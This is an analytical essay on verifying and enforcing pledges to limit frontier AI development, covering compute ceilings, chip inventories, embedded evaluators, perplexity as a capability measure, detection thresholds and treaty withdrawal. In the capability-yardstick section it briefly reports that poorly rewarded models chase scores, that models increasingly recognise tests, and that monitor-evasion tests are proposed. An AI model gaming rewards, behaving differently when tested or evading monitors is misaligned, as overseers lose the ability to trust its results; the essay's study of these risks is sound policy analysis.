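| Not to attack a rival's data centres | Wreckage, or machines that stop working | Minutes for a missile; months or never for sabotage |

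Training a large model takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which is about a month on a thousand chips or five years on sixteen.

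Choosing where to set the limit is harder. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside estimates (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A ceiling of 10²⁶ would not have blocked those models. Developers can also keep improving their models under any ceiling by finding better algorithms and data.

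A company that promises not to use a new model for research has to change only what happens on its own computers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and had some part in more than 90 per cent. A breach would appear the same day in a log of which model did which task, but the company writes the log. Anthropic's 14-day wait also exempts safety research. Anthropic calculated that safety took 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of July, so a jump in that share during the 14 days would be a reason to ask questions.

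If AI companies pledge not to release models above an agreed capability level, any release that breaks the pledge will be public. Rivals can test a released model within hours, though they may argue for weeks about whether it exceeds that level. The pledge still allows a company to use a stronger model internally.

A missile strike on a data centre would be as obvious as one on a nuclear reactor. Sabotage is harder to attribute because computers and cooling systems also fail on their own, and cyberattacks are hard to attribute for the same reasons as commercial hacking. Governments could make a separate promise not to use each kind of attack, so that an unexplained fault would not end the promise about missiles.

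### Counting chips and checking their work

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks. Both groups assume that the cheating party may be a well-funded, skilled government.

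Each government would first declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could move them unseen. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could add new ones to the count as they were produced. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, since many small sites can train one model together.

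Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. The chip would use a secret key to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This check requires no visit and reveals only a rough location. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so chips would first need better protection against key extraction.

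Next, each data centre would account for how its chips were used. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could confirm what the chips did in 95 per cent of those hours, 360,000 would remain unexplained. That is about half of what a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations needs, so a data centre could complete one in about two months using only unexplained hours. Two data centres with the same gap could do it in about one month by combining their hours.

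Inspectors could check a declared computing job by running part of it again on computers that both sides trust and seeing whether the results match. They could also attach devices to the network cables and compare the data passing between chips with the declared work, or use power meters to estimate how hard the chips were working. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal what a state's chips were doing if the state wanted to disguise it.

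A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip answering users in text sends out very little. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. They would have to monitor the hardware but would not need to see any code.

To verify a promise about capability, both sides also need to know that the model they test is the one in use. Some chips have a secure area that can run only code both sides have approved and can confirm that the two models match. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this check soon, but thought existing chips might not withstand an attack by a state.

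The last three of Baker and colleagues' layers rely on people. Large AI projects employ many engineers, and any of them might report a breach to a whistleblower programme or reveal it in an interview. A government could try to prevent this by choosing loyal staff. National intelligence agencies can look for breaches without anyone's permission, but they may be unable to show other countries what they have found.

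| Method | Readiness, according to the two reports |
|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Possible at once, if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available with little preparation, but may not work |
| Slow outside connections | Minor changes to existing technology |
| A tamper-proof processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version |
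| Re-running work on trusted computers | Years of development, and a site both sides trust |
| Security features built into chips | Unsolved problems; some chips may need replacing |

The two years that Scher and Thiergart gave for the add-on processor in November 2024 have passed, but the technology still seems to be at an early stage. In August 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, test hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Governments that signed a compute limit now would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and spies.

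### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can observe activity that outsiders cannot detect. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information.

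METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI had also announced by early December that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluator.

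An evaluator with access like METR's could probably confirm when a training run began and whether a company kept a new model out of capability research for 14 days. METR's team was already in the building when Anthropic announced its training delay, although Tech Trenches complained that no outsider could audit the delay. The evaluators could not rule out a secret project elsewhere. To verify a pledge between two companies, both would have to admit evaluators and let them answer the same questions.

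Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework that would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers cannot choose the most lenient one. At present Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Evaluators would also have to be paid, and a fee from the developer would itself be a financial tie. A common fund that all developers paid into would be safer.

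Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks, Anthropic's own comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's team will use most of its capacity keeping up with the company's documents. His objection matters less for a narrow pledge, because checking one promise with a set date is a much smaller job than auditing a whole developer.

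A rival can learn whether Anthropic kept a promise without seeing redacted findings, because it needs only a yes or no from someone it trusts. The public has to rely on trust too. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and reported that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted, so the public has to take METR's word for a great deal.

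### A yardstick for capability

Companies that promise to stop at some level of capability have to agree on how to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Researchers score the model by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then dropping the minus sign. A lower score, called the log-perplexity or loss, means better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics when they reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37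 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the models that scored 0.76.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to use perplexity and other measurements to set staged limits like those Altman and Brockman proposed.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. It covers only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which Anthropic scored on its version of a general capability index:

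| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 set by the companies would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

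Kaplan also worries that companies might respond to a limit by training smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models grew larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. Kaplan cautions that the models have also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

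The two scientists disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies that use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from testing on its own internal code, which no rival could use without seeing it. Evaluators could make results easier to compare by testing every company's model on the same new text and scoring it per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

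Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants embedded auditors and a waiting period before internal use. Combining measures would give a better picture of the danger, but if one measure rose and another fell, each company could claim to have kept its word. The companies could avoid this by agreeing that the limit applies when a model passes any one of the thresholds. That rule would have applied to o3, though it would also hold back some models that are not especially dangerous.

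### What inspection gives away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but doing so may leave it vulnerable. Khrushchev, for example, feared that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was. If no level of inspection can reassure the rival while keeping the state safe, the two will not reach an agreement, even if both want one.

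Verifying a pledge can expose information that AI developers and governments want to protect. An inspector who reruns part of a training job may see the code a competitor would most like to copy, and a device on a network cable could be used for spying. A government may refuse to provide a complete list of its chips and their locations unless it trusts its rival not to use the list to plan an attack. India and Pakistan give only vague coordinates for their nuclear sites, but inspectors would need exact locations to find the buildings and count the chips.

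Baker and colleagues hope to verify pledges without exposing secret data. Equipment that both sides have examined would check the data and report only whether it complied. Much of that equipment does not exist yet, but embedded evaluators already do something similar. For example, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what METR's embedded team sees.

The detection formula for the repeated game shows how exposure can undermine a pledge. Suppose two developers have promised not to train above a compute limit. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each earns 10 a quarter if both keep the promise and 7 if both race, while a developer that breaks it alone earns 16. Each values the next quarter at 0.9 of this one. A developer gains 6 (16 − 10) in a quarter when it alone breaks the promise, and loses 3 (10 − 7) in each quarter when both race. To deter a breach,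 the chance of detection must be at least (0.1 × 6)/(0.9 × 3), or about 22 per cent a quarter.

If inspections reveal secrets, each developer loses something every quarter that the pledge lasts. Like legal exposure, this loss raises the chance of detection needed to deter a breach.

| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a breach | Cost of exposed secrets | Chance needed | Does keeping the pledge pay? |
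|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | 15% | 0 | 22% | No |
| The same, plus chip counts and cameras | 45% | 1 | 33% | Yes |
| The same, plus full access to code and models | 65% | 2 | 67% | No |

The most thorough inspections catch the most breaches, but here they also make the pledge no longer worth keeping. If better equipment could catch the same 65 per cent of breaches at a cost of 1, the pledge would hold comfortably. If a secret training run were worth 40 instead of 16, no inspection would be enough to make the pledge hold.

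### Making a breach costly

The simplest response to a breach is to stop keeping the pledge too. This is a stronger deterrent if the injured side can catch up quickly. A developer with idle chips could start training within days, but one without them might have to build a data centre first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. The prospect of the other side withdrawing will not deter a developer that expects to win the race anyway. Withdrawing also restarts the race, which puts people who had no part in the pledge at risk.

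Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply, unless they develop a way to shut down each other's chips. Reputation matters most to a country that still expects to gain from trade, and nobody knows how much countries with advanced AI will need to trade. The poor record of simple non-aggression pacts suggests that reputation is not enough when the temptation to break a pledge is strong. A company may have more to fear from a damaged reputation than a country does, since its customers, investors and employees can leave.

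Two companies could also put down deposits. In the example above, if a developer caught cheating forfeited 10 in the next quarter, the required chance of detection when no secrets are exposed would fall from 22 to 17 per cent. The improvement is modest because the cheat would already lose 27 from the end of the pledge. The companies would need legal permission first because of antitrust law.

Amodei wants legislation because, he argues, one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His outline would require developers to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain limits without matching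 progress on safety. Anthropic's June framework would add civil penalties for false statements, whistleblower protection and a duty to report serious security incidents within 15 days. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obey the new rules.

A law of this kind would avoid the antitrust problem and would not depend on rivals to punish a breach, but people would still need to check compliance. Outsiders can't observe a 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for research any more than a 14-day one, so that part of Amodei's plan depends on his embedded evaluators. Some politicians think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers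 Warn*.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would go much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is harder to detect because it needs less hardware.

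Treaty members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to pressure other countries, and would "disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed". Scher and colleagues want these powers because they think an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. They accept that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

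If disruption includes sabotage or air strikes, a government could not accept this treaty and also promise never to attack a rival's data centres. That promise would need an exception for proven violations, and each side would fear that the other might invent a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action taken with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, such as chips that outsiders can switch off.

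### Leaving without cheating

A party that can leave a pledge openly has less reason to break it in secret. Finke's survey covers treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of these treaties specifies how the parties would know that it had achieved its purpose, and most deal only with a member that wants to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

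A fixed expiry date creates the last-round problem of the repeated game. Finke recognises that developers who expect the limit to expire would spend the final months preparing to race. The possibility of an extension helps a little because it leaves the end uncertain. The parties could also forbid some of these preparations, but inspectors would then have more to check.

Finke would also let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but some governments still consider it bound by the treaty. A clause that lets each member decide what counts as extraordinary is easy to use but can lead to disputes over whether a withdrawal is valid.

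The notice period would be four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements Finke uses for comparison. The figure is based on the time an outsider would need to build a large data centre. But a departing member might already have one, and could switch its chips from serving customers to training a new model on the day its notice expired. The other members would need their own chips ready by then, and would want inspectors to stay in the departing member's data centres until the last day.
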